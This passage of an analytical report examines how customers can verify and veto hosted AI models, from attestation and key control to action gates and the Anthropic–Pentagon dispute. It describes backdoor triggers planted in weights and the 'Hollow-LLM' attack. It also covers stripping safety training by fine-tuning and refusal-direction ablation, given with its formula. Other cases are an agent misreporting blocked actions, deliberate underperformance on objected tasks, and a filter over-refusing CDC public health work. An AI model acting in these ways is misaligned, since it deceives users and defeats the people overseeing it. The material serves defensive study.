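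In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using chips from NVIDIA, Intel and Google. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises that attestation will rest on at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak users' data. An attacker should then have to defeat both to forge it. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of the Google hardware in use. The extension began as a preview, with protections still being added over the summer. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple kept its own servers running alongside it.

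The new arrangement spreads trust in the hardware, but not control of the software. Apple's devices still trust only software that Apple has approved.

### Attestation for other models

Tinfoil, a company that hosts language models in sealed machines, uses attestation for models that anyone can download. It publishes fingerprints of the firmware, the system software and the weights, and puts the measurements of each release in a public log. The server that routes requests also runs in a sealed area, so customers can check its software.

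A server usually loads the model's weights from disk after it has started, when the chip has already finished measuring the software. A provider could therefore pass attestation with the right software and then load the wrong model. Tinfoil (2026) prevents this with a Merkle tree over the weights. The measured software contains the tree's final fingerprint and checks each block against it when the server reads from disk. Android phones have used this method to protect their system software since 2013.

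The clinic could use such a service to check its assistant in two ways, which Tinfoil's *Verification Types* distinguishes. A check before each connection can stop the clinic's software from sending data, while a later audit using the log can only detect a problem.

Providers that keep their weights secret are also interested in attestation. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a service in which a program on the customer's side checks the evidence from machines with AMD chips before the customer sends any data. For Intel machines, Intel's own service checks the evidence. Cohere supplies the customer's program, so a cautious clinic would want someone else to inspect it. Anthropic has also described a design in which attestation determines which software may use the keys that decrypt users' data.

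Who can check a system depends on who has the list of acceptable measurements. In Google's Private AI Compute, the machines check one another against internal reference values. That keeps out machines an intruder has tampered with, but it doesn't help a customer who wants to check Google.

### Whom the clinic has to trust

Breaking an enclave takes either a security bug or active collusion, and such bugs have been found before (Bednar 2026, *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*). Some attacks exploit flaws in the chip's design, while others infer secrets from side channels such as timing or patterns of memory use. In 2025, academic researchers attached inexpensive equipment to the memory of servers they controlled and extracted the keys that Intel chips used to sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can sign a false attestation about any software.

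Physical attacks are especially worrying here because the clinic wants to check the provider, and the provider or a company it pays has the machine and can most easily open it. Apple's defences include imaging the components of its original servers, sealing each server with a tamper switch, and spreading requests so that one compromised server can read only a small share of them. These measures work well against thieves and rogue employees, but less well against the company that runs the servers.

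The log also needs checking, because it could show the clinic a list that includes a harmful release while showing researchers a list without it. transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* describes the usual defence, in which independent witnesses check that the log only grows, then sign each version. The clinic's software accepts only versions they have signed. A dishonest witness is hard to catch, because witnesses keep no history of what they have signed. The proposed remedy is to run the witnesses in sealed hardware as well, which again means trusting chip makers.

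Someone also has to read the software. Sachde warns that a backdoor hidden in attested software would go undetected, because the measurements would be correct. As a safeguard for transparency logs, Sachde suggests having different organisations write the software and operate the service. By the same standard, an AI provider that writes its own attested software offers weaker evidence than one that runs software from an independent group.

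The two kinds of proof and attestation compare like this:

| | Path checks (Anchuri and colleagues) | Zero-knowledge proof (Song) | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Milliseconds | About 100 times the cost of answering | Roughly 3% to 15% of throughput on one chip |
| Secrecy | Reveals some weights and activations | Keeps weights and prompts hidden | Can keep weights hidden; public inspection exposes the software |
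| Trust | Assumes the cheat simply runs another model | Cryptography and the proof software | Chip makers, the machine's owner, software authors and log witnesses |
| Coverage | Weights | Weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule, but not separate filters | Whatever the chip or the measured software checks |
| Largest use | 7 billion weights | 600 million weights in full | Commercial services |

For now, attestation is the only one of these methods that is practical for a clinic using a large secret model. However, Song notes that it requires particular types of graphics chip and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Full mathematical proof would protect better against a provider that owns the hardware, but it would first have to take far less computation. A provider could combine the two by attesting every machine and proving a small random sample of replies.

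### The right system, but who agreed to it?

Every method here compares the running system with a fingerprint, and someone has to choose that fingerprint. If the provider publishes a new model ID, replies can come with valid proofs for the new model that same day. The proofs help the clinic only if its software compares them with record 7, which both sides signed, rather than with the provider's latest published ID. On Apple's system, the device makes the comparison, but Apple chooses the approved releases. Users therefore get good evidence of which software handles their data but can't veto the next version.

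Tinfoil (2026) describes a "verifiable clean room", in which an auditor supplies a test and a laboratory supplies its model weights. The two first agree on what will run, and attestation then confirms that this is what ran. The clinic and the provider could do the same for the clinic's assistant by both signing record 7 before any machine that matches it goes into service. The signatures would show that the clinic agreed to the record, and attestation would show that the provider kept to it.

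The clinic may sign a configuration that contains something it would have refused. Suppose the hidden system prompt tells the assistant to steer patients towards a sponsor's medicines. The clinic signed the prompt's fingerprint without seeing the text, and every proof is valid because the assistant is using that prompt. Song's threat model explicitly includes a provider that commits to a malicious configuration. The clinic could require an independent reviewer to read the prompt under a confidentiality agreement and check it against the fingerprint.

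Weights are much harder to review, because nobody can read them like a prompt. A provider could train a model to behave normally until a certain phrase or date appears, and then give different advice. The clinic might test the model for two months without meeting the trigger. The provider wouldn't need to swap anything later, because the planted behaviour would already be in the model both sides had approved. Tests can find some planted behaviour, but no known method reliably rules it out in a large model.

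Song describes another, simpler way to mislead users with hidden weights. In the "Hollow-LLM" attack, a model with a large public architecture contains zeros or specially arranged numbers that make much of the calculation trivial. The provider can then prove that it ran the committed weights, even though it did less computation than the model's size implies. The clinic can use the fingerprint to check that the file is the same as yesterday's, but not that it was ever the model the provider advertised.

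The provider could also change the assistant's advice without changing the prompt, the weights or the model ID. If the committed prompt tells the assistant to fetch the latest medicines policy from the provider's server, the provider only has to edit that policy. FlashProve-Next ties a particular reply to what a tool returned, but doesn't check whether what it returned was true. To close this gap, the clinic would have to list the policy as part of the configuration or have the assistant fetch it from the clinic's own server.

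## Can a user hold a key that the provider cannot bypass?

A record signed by both sides can stop an unapproved change only if the clinic also has an enforcement point that the provider can't alter. Companies already sell something close to this for stored data. For actions and the model itself, the clinic would have to rely on newer designs, adapt tools built for other purposes, or run the model on its own machines.

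### Asking before looking

Microsoft's Customer Lockbox lets customers refuse to show their data to Microsoft's engineers. Microsoft describes the usual sequence for Azure, its cloud service:

1. The clinic reports a fault that an engineer can't fix with the ordinary tools.
2. The engineer requests temporary access, which a Microsoft manager may also have to approve.
3. If the work requires customer data, the people the clinic has chosen as approvers get an email.
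4. They approve or deny the request. If nobody answers within four days, it expires.
5. If they approve it, the engineer gets access for a stated period, and a log records the decision.

Microsoft can't gain access by waiting, because an unanswered request counts as refused. For Microsoft 365, its office software, Microsoft gives approvers 12 hours to answer, limits access to four hours, and logs what the engineer does. This version also covers conversations with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the software's AI assistant.

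Microsoft's own access system enforces the approval requirement, and some kinds of access bypass that system. On Azure, the clinic gets no request when Microsoft acts in an emergency outside its standard procedures, which can include investigating a security or abuse incident. It also gets none when an engineer comes across data by accident or when Microsoft answers a legal demand. Microsoft says the emergencies are rare and that most don't require customer data. But Lockbox isn't a real dual key by the test Wu, Wang and Zhang propose, because Microsoft can use the emergency route without the clinic's approval.

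On Power Platform, Microsoft's set of tools for building business software, Customer Lockbox doesn't cover features that run on Azure OpenAI unless a feature's documentation says otherwise, according to Microsoft's *Securely access customer data by using Customer Lockbox in Power Platform*. It also doesn't apply when Microsoft staff manually review data that customers have shared for Copilot features. Customers who approve an access request can't withdraw their approval for eight hours.

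The clinic can check that Microsoft follows the process by comparing the emails it received with the history of requests, or by reading an outside auditor's report. The emails and the history both come from Microsoft. Comparing them might reveal a missing email, but not an engineer who looked at the data without making a request.

### A key kept somewhere else

Google's Key Access Justifications can put a computer that Google doesn't run in control of a customer's encryption key. Google encrypts the customer's stored data, and the customer can leave the key with an outside company, the external key manager. Whenever a Google service needs the key, it sends a request with a code giving the reason, and the key manager approves or denies the request under the customer's policy. Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications* says that with some of these companies, the policy runs only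 at the external key manager. Google Cloud concludes that Google has no way to decrypt the stored data without the customer's approval.

This gives the clinic a much stronger veto than Lockbox does. The clinic could even refuse requests that Google makes because of a legal demand, since these have their own code. A court could still order the clinic to hand the data over, but the clinic would know about it.

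The main weakness is that Google writes the reasons. The key manager can refuse a request but can't verify the stated reason, so the clinic relies on Google's promise to protect the integrity of the codes. Some codes also reveal little. Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes* lists one for services that don't fully support the system and another for cases where no reason is available, perhaps because of a bug.

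A third vague code covers requests made while an internal fault prevents the use of a more precise code. The request might come from the clinic's own staff, or from Google staff protecting the system's reliability. Google recommends allowing this code because refusing it could cause an outage that makes the clinic's records unavailable. But a clinic that follows this advice may let Google's staff in without knowing it.

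The clinic's control also ends once the key manager approves a request, because Key Access Justifications governs only the step from stored data to data in use. The clinic can therefore block access to stored conversations, but not to a question a nurse is currently asking.

### Keys for AI services

OpenAI and Anthropic also let some business customers hold an encryption key. According to OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ*, OpenAI encrypts the customer's data with data keys, then has the customer's key system encrypt those data keys with a master key that OpenAI never sees. To read a stored conversation, OpenAI must have the customer's key system decrypt the relevant data key. OpenAI then keeps that data key in memory for up to about an hour to save time, so it may still be able to read the data for that long after the customer withdraws the master key. The customer's log of key requests also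 can't show how often OpenAI read the data, because one request can cover many messages.

If the clinic withdraws the master key, the workspace stops working and its data becomes permanently unreadable, even if the clinic attaches a new key. Anthropic's system has the same one-hour delay and the same permanent loss of data, according to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*. It leaves older data under Anthropic's own keys and doesn't cover caches or data that Anthropic deletes within 24 hours. In June 2026 it also didn't yet support organisations that had turned on Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American law on health data, so it would have excluded many clinics.

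With either system, the clinic would have to destroy its own records to stop an engineer from reading one of them. The key therefore helps when the clinic is leaving a provider or responding to a break-in, but is nearly useless in an ordinary disagreement.

### Who watches for misuse?

Providers have a reason to read customers' data, because some attacks show up only across many conversations. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began requiring businesses to let it keep their conversations for 30 days. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use the model as a result. In August, OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing. Axios contrasted it with Anthropic's rule in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic then announced its own alternative,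 Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and planned to make it broadly available that autumn.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems can both keep the logs in storage the customer controls while the provider's software searches them for misuse, but they differ in who gets the alerts. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes Anthropic's system, which sends the alerts to the customer and doesn't require review by any Anthropic employee. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes the head of security at Wells Fargo: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes OpenAI's system, in which OpenAI receives the type of risk and its severity, but not the text, and can use this information to decide whether to act against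 the customer.

This division of labour is a clear improvement on handing over the logs, but it is incomplete. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that a promise that employees can't see the data doesn't cover the company's systems. The provider's software still has to read the data to search it. When that article appeared, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

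OpenAI also reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero retention for particular customers, after telling them in writing. Its staff may then read content that its classifiers have flagged, if OpenAI considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. The written notice makes this an open override, and the clinic could stop sending data before the change took effect.

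Anthropic's version protects customers more and Anthropic less. If a customer's management is behind the misuse, the alert goes to the people responsible. Anthropic's announcement does not specify what happens when a customer ignores an alert.

Neither system gives the customer any control over the model. Anthropic states that its options don't change how the model behaves. The provider could install the high-dose filter even if every log were under the clinic's key.

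### A store for one person's data

Most of these products are for organisations, but in 2025 some security specialists argued for separating individuals' personal data from the AI systems that use it. A good personal assistant needs a lot of information about its user, including purchases, messages and preferences. At present, each provider tends to build its own profile of the user, which may be wrong or out of date, and the user may have no good way to correct it.

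Under this proposal, people would keep the data in a store of their own and let different AI systems read selected parts. They could correct mistakes, withdraw access quickly, and see who had read what. The store would have to keep out attackers who want to steal data or plant false information. It would also have to let users prove to others, such as a bank, that some entries are accurate, and be simple enough for people with no security training. Solid, a project started by the web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, already tries to separate people's data from the services that use it.

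The data store would enforce access, and the user or a company they choose would run it. This would give home users a real veto over new access to their data. They could also take their history with them to a new provider, and easier switching would make a refusal more credible.

Supporters also expect a store to make manipulation harder, since users could see which data the AI relied on. This seems right for manipulation that depends on false records, but an assistant can still give biased advice after reading an accurate one. A provider can also keep a copy of any data it has read.

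### A gate for actions

The clinic can enforce limits on an AI system's actions from its own computers. *HGC* (Majid, 2026) proposes a Host Governance Contract that divides the work between two parts of an AI agent system. The runtime, which a provider may supply, plans the work and proposes actions. The host, which answers to the customer, decides whether to allow each protected action and carries it out. The host also keeps the passwords and network connections, so the runtime can't act by itself.

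If the clinic's assistant wanted to order medicines, this would happen:

1. The assistant proposes an order, with the supplier, amount and delivery address.
2. The host works out exactly what it would send. It checks whether the person the assistant is working for may place such an order, and whether a manager also has to approve it.
3. If the answer is yes, the host creates a right to send that exact order once.
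4. Just before sending, the host checks everything again and uses up the right. It then sends the order.

If the assistant changes the address after the manager approves, the order needs a new approval. If the connection fails after step 4, the host records the result as unknown and blocks any action that might repeat the order. In Majid's example, the organisation then switches to another provider's agent, which proposes the same purchase under a new number. The host holds the proposal, finds the first order in the purchasing system, and does not send the duplicate.

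Keeping approvals and unfinished work on the host makes it easier to change providers, which was Majid's goal. It also gives the clinic a veto that the provider can't remove by updating the model. However, the contract allows one product to be both host and runtime, and a provider that ran such a product would also control the gate.

Majid hasn't yet reported an implementation or any measurements. The paper proposes 13 tests for anyone who builds one. One test crashes the host before, during and after it sends an action, to see whether it sends the action twice. Another changes an attachment after approval, and a third submits a machine's approval where the rules require a person's. Testers have to watch the target system as well as the agent's reports, because the agent could report that the host blocked an action that went through by another route. They also have to check that permitted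 work gets done, since an agent that refused everything would pass many of the safety tests.

The guarantee covers only actions that pass through the host. If the assistant has another password for the supplier's website, it can act there without going through the gate. Some existing products that look like gates also don't always block actions. Amazon's AgentCore, for example, can block an agent's tool calls, but in log-only mode it only records the calls it would have blocked.

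Users of dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, can set Custom Rules, and a separate check takes place before a dot acts, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). This may well prevent many mistakes, but OpenAI supplies both the agent and the check, so users depend on OpenAI to apply their rules.

### Why the gate misses slanted advice

Majid's contract does not govern how the runtime reasons. The host can check a payment's recipient and amount against a rule, and no money moves unless the host sends the instruction. But advice takes effect when someone reads and believes it. The gate detects only a permitted action, such as displaying a reply to a nurse, and bad advice in that reply may not break any rule.

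Suppose three medicines are equally suitable for a common condition. A fair assistant would suggest each a third of the time, but the provider has quietly arranged for a sponsor's product to come up half the time. Every reply is medically acceptable, so even a pharmacist who reads them all one by one would find nothing to block. The bias appears only in the totals. If the fair share is p₀ and the biased share is p₁, the number of replies the clinic needs in order to detect it is roughly

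n = [ 1.645 × ( √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁)) ) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

The figure 1.645 sets the chance of a false alarm and the chance of missing the bias at 5% each. The required n is about 92 to detect a rise from a third to a half, and about 560 to detect a rise from a third to 40%. The clinic would also have to know that the fair share was a third, and the fair share is rarely so clear with real patients.

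Slanted advice can also lead the manager to approve a bad action. If the assistant persuades the manager that the sponsor's medicine is the best buy, the manager will approve the order and the host will correctly send it. Majid acknowledges that a precise record of approval can't prevent a rushed decision or one based on a misleading preview. To protect the advice it receives, the clinic needs some control over the configuration that produces that advice.

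### Two votes on the code

Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) lets several organisations run a service that none of them controls alone. The service runs in enclaves on several machines. Its members vote on changes, and a program called the "constitution" determines which proposals pass. Whoever runs the machines can switch them off, but a machine can join the service only if its attestation (the chip's signed report of its software) matches a version the members have approved. A signed ledger records the proposals and votes.

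The default constitution requires a majority, but members can write a stricter one. If the provider and the clinic were the only members and the constitution required both votes, they would have a dual-key rule for changes to that service.

CCF isn't designed to run a large language model. It can, however, guard a key that the model's machines need, and Microsoft has built services on it that release keys only to approved software. Applied to the clinic's assistant, it could work like this:

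1. The provider proposes record 8, and both sides vote for it.
2. A machine loads record 8, and its chip reports what it has loaded.
3. The CCF service compares the report with the approved list. If they match, it gives the machine the key for decrypting the clinic's questions.
4. A machine running anything else gets no key and can't read a single question.

The protection depends on which key the service guards. The provider could ignore a key to the weights, because it trained the model and can keep another copy, but it has no other copy of the questions patients will ask tomorrow. It could still load record 8 without the clinic's vote, but the new version would have no questions from the clinic to answer. This gives the clinic control it otherwise lacks in a hosted service, because the provider needs those questions for an update to take effect. The key also prevents the unapproved version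 from running on the clinic's data, whereas most methods for hosted models only detect it.

The arrangement has several weak points:

- Every component that reads the questions has to be on the approved list. If the provider's website decrypts them before passing them to the model, the provider can read or redirect them there.
- The members can vote to change the constitution. If the provider could do this alone, it could abolish the clinic's vote.
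- If all the machines fail, members restart the service by combining their shares of a recovery key. The provider must not have enough shares to do so by itself.
- The provider, or a company it pays, still has the machines and may be able to attack the chips.

In a service with 10,000 customers and majority voting, the clinic would have one vote in 10,000. Giving each customer its own service would avoid this, but the provider would again have to maintain many versions at once.

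Providers are interested in at least some of these components. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* describes work at OpenAI on combining sealed hardware with safety checks, and lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the difficulties. The clinic would most want its vote to count in those situations. No provider appears to offer ordinary customers such a vote on model updates.

### A chip that enforces the agreement

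Another approach would put enforcement in hardware that neither the provider nor the user could reach. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, the "guarantee processor". Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could refuse to run anything that broke an agreed set of rules. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip. This tamper response would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

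The proposal is mainly about agreements between countries. In one use, a country that leads in AI lets another run its model on sealed chips that the second country controls. The second country gets private access that the developer can't revoke, but it can't copy the model, modify it or remove its safeguards. If this were possible on a small scale, a provider could install record 7 on a sealed machine at the clinic, which would prevent the clinic from deleting the provider's filters and the provider from replacing the model.

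Someone still has to write the rules and change them later. Petrie and colleagues leave open who that should be, with options ranging from the chip's owner to a group of states that must agree. An owner can't cancel a commitment if only someone else can change it, but that other party then holds the stronger key.

The firmware, the guarantee processor's own software, raises the same problem. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could stop working unless it installs regular updates, for instance every three months. This would keep security fixes and rules current. But if only the provider could issue updates, it could end the clinic's "irrevocable" access within three months by withholding them, or use the next update to add a new rule.

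If every update required both signatures, the provider could not add a rule on its own, but either side could shut the machine down by refusing to sign. Letting the chip run indefinitely without updates would protect the clinic's access but would leave security holes open. The two sides could agree that the chip keeps running under the old rules and accepts only updates both have signed, but they would still need a procedure for urgent repairs.

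For now this is only a research proposal, and a clinic can't buy such a machine. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was technically feasible, but said several technical problems remained and early versions might have to compromise on security. The machine's case would have to withstand attacks by governments, and everyone would have to trust the factory that made it. Petrie and colleagues also want the design to be fully open source so that all parties can inspect it.

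### The clinic's own copy

The clinic can already get full control by downloading an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) and running it on its own machines. Patients' questions then stay on the clinic's network, and the provider cannot reach the running system unless the clinic's software downloads updates automatically.

This takes hardware and skilled staff. The memory needed for the weights alone is

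memory = number of weights × bytes per weight

A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each needs 140 gigabytes of memory. One with a trillion weights needs about 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte each, which is far more than an ordinary office computer has. If the clinic rents machines from a cloud company instead, that company may be able to alter the model, so part of the original problem remains.

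The clinic would also have to install fixes itself. If someone discovered the hidden-instruction flaw on a Friday night, the developer could publish a fix, but the flaw would remain until the clinic installed it. The weights could also contain behaviour planted during training, and controlling the machine would not help the clinic detect it.

When a user has the model's weights, the provider keeps almost no control. A licence can forbid certain uses, but the provider can't see whether the user obeys it. Limits trained into the weights are harder to remove than separate filters, but users can remove them too. In 2023, researchers removed most of the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 chat models for less than $200 by training it further on examples of complying with harmful requests.

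Later work found a method that needs no retraining. When a chat model is about to refuse a request, its activations tend to shift in one particular direction. Researchers can find this direction by comparing the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. If a is the list of activations at some point in the model and r is the direction, scaled to length 1, they replace a with

a′ = a − (a · r) r

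The term a · r measures how far the activations point in the refusal direction, and the formula subtracts that part. Anyone with the weights can build this change into them permanently. In 2024, the method sharply reduced refusals in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights, with little effect on their other abilities.

Developers can make safeguards harder to remove by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, because a user then has to teach the model something it never learned. This has held up better against retraining than teaching the model to refuse. But a user can still put the missing information into the prompt or train the model on it for longer. Neither method gives the provider a veto comparable to refusing service.

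The table lists what each side can still do alone under each design, assuming that the design works as intended.

| Design | Who controls the enforcement point | What the provider can do alone | What the user can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer Lockbox | Microsoft | Reach data in an emergency or for a legal demand; change the model | Refuse ordinary requests from engineers |
| External key with reasons | Key manager chosen by the user | Misstate a reason; use data already unlocked; change the model | Refuse to unlock stored data |
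| Customer-held logs with automated monitoring | User for storage; provider for the monitoring software | Change the model, or the terms after notice | Restrict who reads the logs; ignore alerts, in Anthropic's version |
| Personal data store | User, or a company the user picks | Keep what it has read; slant its advice | Correct data and block new access |
| HGC | User's host | Slant advice; change what the agent proposes | Block any action that passes through the host |
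| CCF guarding the key to the user's questions | Provider and user together, if both must vote | End the service; attack the chips if it has the machines | Refuse a new configuration; stop sending questions |
| Sealed chip with a guarantee processor | Whoever can change the rules and firmware | Anything from nothing to a shutdown, depending on who signs updates | Switch the machine off, but not remove the safeguards |
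| Self-hosted open weights | User | Publish new versions and enforce the licence in court | Refuse every update; remove any limit without telling the provider |

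## What did the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon show about vetoes?

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, already had much of the control that the clinic lacks. By 2025 it was running Anthropic's Claude on systems that Anthropic couldn't access, and it tested every new version before installing it. Yet in March 2026 the department declared Anthropic a national security risk, after the company refused to drop two limits on how the military could use the model.

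### Two limits and an ultimatum

The fullest public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, with a looser usage policy than ordinary customers had. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision.

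At first these limits didn't worry the Department. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while discussing a new use of Claude on its GenAI.mil platform, the Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that all the Department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language.

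The phrase sounds like a compromise, but it removes nearly all of the provider's key. If L is everything the law permits, the provider's permitted set P becomes L, and the rule for actions becomes

allowed = L ∩ U

The provider can then object only to illegal uses, and the Department's own lawyers would normally decide first which uses are illegal.

On 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the Department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He threatened either to designate the company a supply-chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The second threat went beyond overriding a veto, because it would have given the user the power to command the provider.

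Amodei refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also barred the military's contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

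The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two different laws. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract, had also written the Department's risk assessment. On the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei about a new draft: "I think we are very close here."

### What each side could actually do

In his assessment, Michael claimed that Anthropic wanted an "operational veto" and might disable Claude during a battle. Lin's findings let us check these claims against each layer of the system.

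| Layer | What Anthropic could do | What the Department could do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Shape how each new version behaves | Test the version and refuse to install it |
| Monitor on Claude Gov | Nothing: it couldn't read the risk scores, and the monitor couldn't intervene | Use the model without the monitor interrupting |
| Usage policy | Rely on the contract | Break the contract without Anthropic seeing |
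| Running model | Nothing: it couldn't access, alter or shut down the model | Run it or stop it |
| Replacement by a new version | Offer one | Decide whether and when to install it |

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the two limits at the centre of the dispute. It couldn't see the Department's prompts. If an analyst had used Claude to sift through millions of Americans' records, the company would probably have found out only from a leak. By Wu, Wang and Zhang's test, the Department needed no one else's cooperation for the forbidden uses.

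By contrast, neither side could change the model alone. Anthropic couldn't update Claude in place, so it had to train a replacement, and the Department had to approve it before it went into use. This arrangement comes close to a real dual key and is far more than any provider offers the clinic.

This description relies heavily on sworn statements from two Anthropic executives, who had an obvious interest in playing down the company's powers. The government had at least as strong an interest in contradicting them but didn't, and by the summer its lawyers had dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a running model. Outside cloud companies were also involved, and Lin didn't examine whether any of them could have altered Claude.

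The commercial version of Claude gives Anthropic a technical veto because its safeguards can intervene in real time. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which used that version, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem. A general filter had blocked legitimate public health work, much as the high-dose filter would block the clinic's, and nothing in the record suggests malice.

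Michael also complained that Anthropic had asked for an "approval role" in operations. He traced this to a meeting on 4 December 2025, when, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to a limit. Lin took this as an offer to relax the usage policy, and found no evidence that the company wanted any other say in operations. Still, the arrangement Michael described would understandably alarm a military negotiator. Everyone knows in advance what a fixed ban covers, so nobody has to call the supplier. Allowing exceptions is meant to soften a limit, but it can turn the limit into the kind of veto the military most fears, because an officer may have to wait for the supplier's answer during an operation, as the Dutch battalion waited at Srebrenica.

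An incident in January had made this worse. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Before the designations, Amodei told the Department that the company did not object to that use, and there is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic tried to stop it.

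### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic had to bring two lawsuits because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Section 3252 lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, and Judge Lin in California heard the challenge to the designation under that law. Challenges to designations under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April, that court refused to suspend the second designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war.

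Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, plant harmful functions in it, or similarly undermine it. Lin read the section as aimed at covert acts and hacking, not at a company that openly insists on contract terms. She also found no articulable reason to suspect Anthropic of planning sabotage.

The government's changing explanation also counted against it. On 17 March, Michael swore that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later, he discussed only the risks of updates. By the final arguments, the government said it feared that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to fit its own moral views.

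That is a fear of silent override, and it has some basis, since tests can miss behaviour planted in training. But every company that trains a large model poses that risk, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box". Lin also noted that if the government feared secret changes whatever the contract said, Anthropic couldn't have removed that fear by accepting "all lawful uses" on 27 February.

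The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found the 2018 law much broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. The court had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version.

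The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the two rulings are compatible on the definition of a supply-chain risk. They conflict more directly over why the Department acted.

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk? | An adversary | Any person |
| Does motive matter? | Yes, the law concerns covert and hostile acts | No |
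| What about new versions? | The Department tests them and decides when to install them | Anthropic shapes them, and the Department can't do without them |
| Why did the Department act? | Largely to punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Should it have given notice first? | Yes | Urgency justified notice afterwards, and any error did no harm |
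| Were milder measures considered? | Nothing in the record shows it | The Secretary could choose "a clean break" over a slow inquiry |
| Result | Designation and wider boycott set aside | Exclusion stands |

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she argued that "manipulate" should mean something similarly subversive and deceptive. On this reading, the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

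Henderson has the better argument for anyone who cares about silent overrides. If the law treats open and hidden limits alike, a provider that strongly objects to certain tasks has a reason to keep quiet, sign the contract, and train its next model to perform badly at them. The majority's reading may be grammatically correct, but it penalises providers for being honest about their vetoes.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. CCIA, an association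 of technology companies, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a risk.

The petition was apparently still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expected the full court to take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, Anthropic remains excluded under the 2018 law. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider boycott but doesn't require the Department to buy anything from it.

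### The trouble with a frozen model

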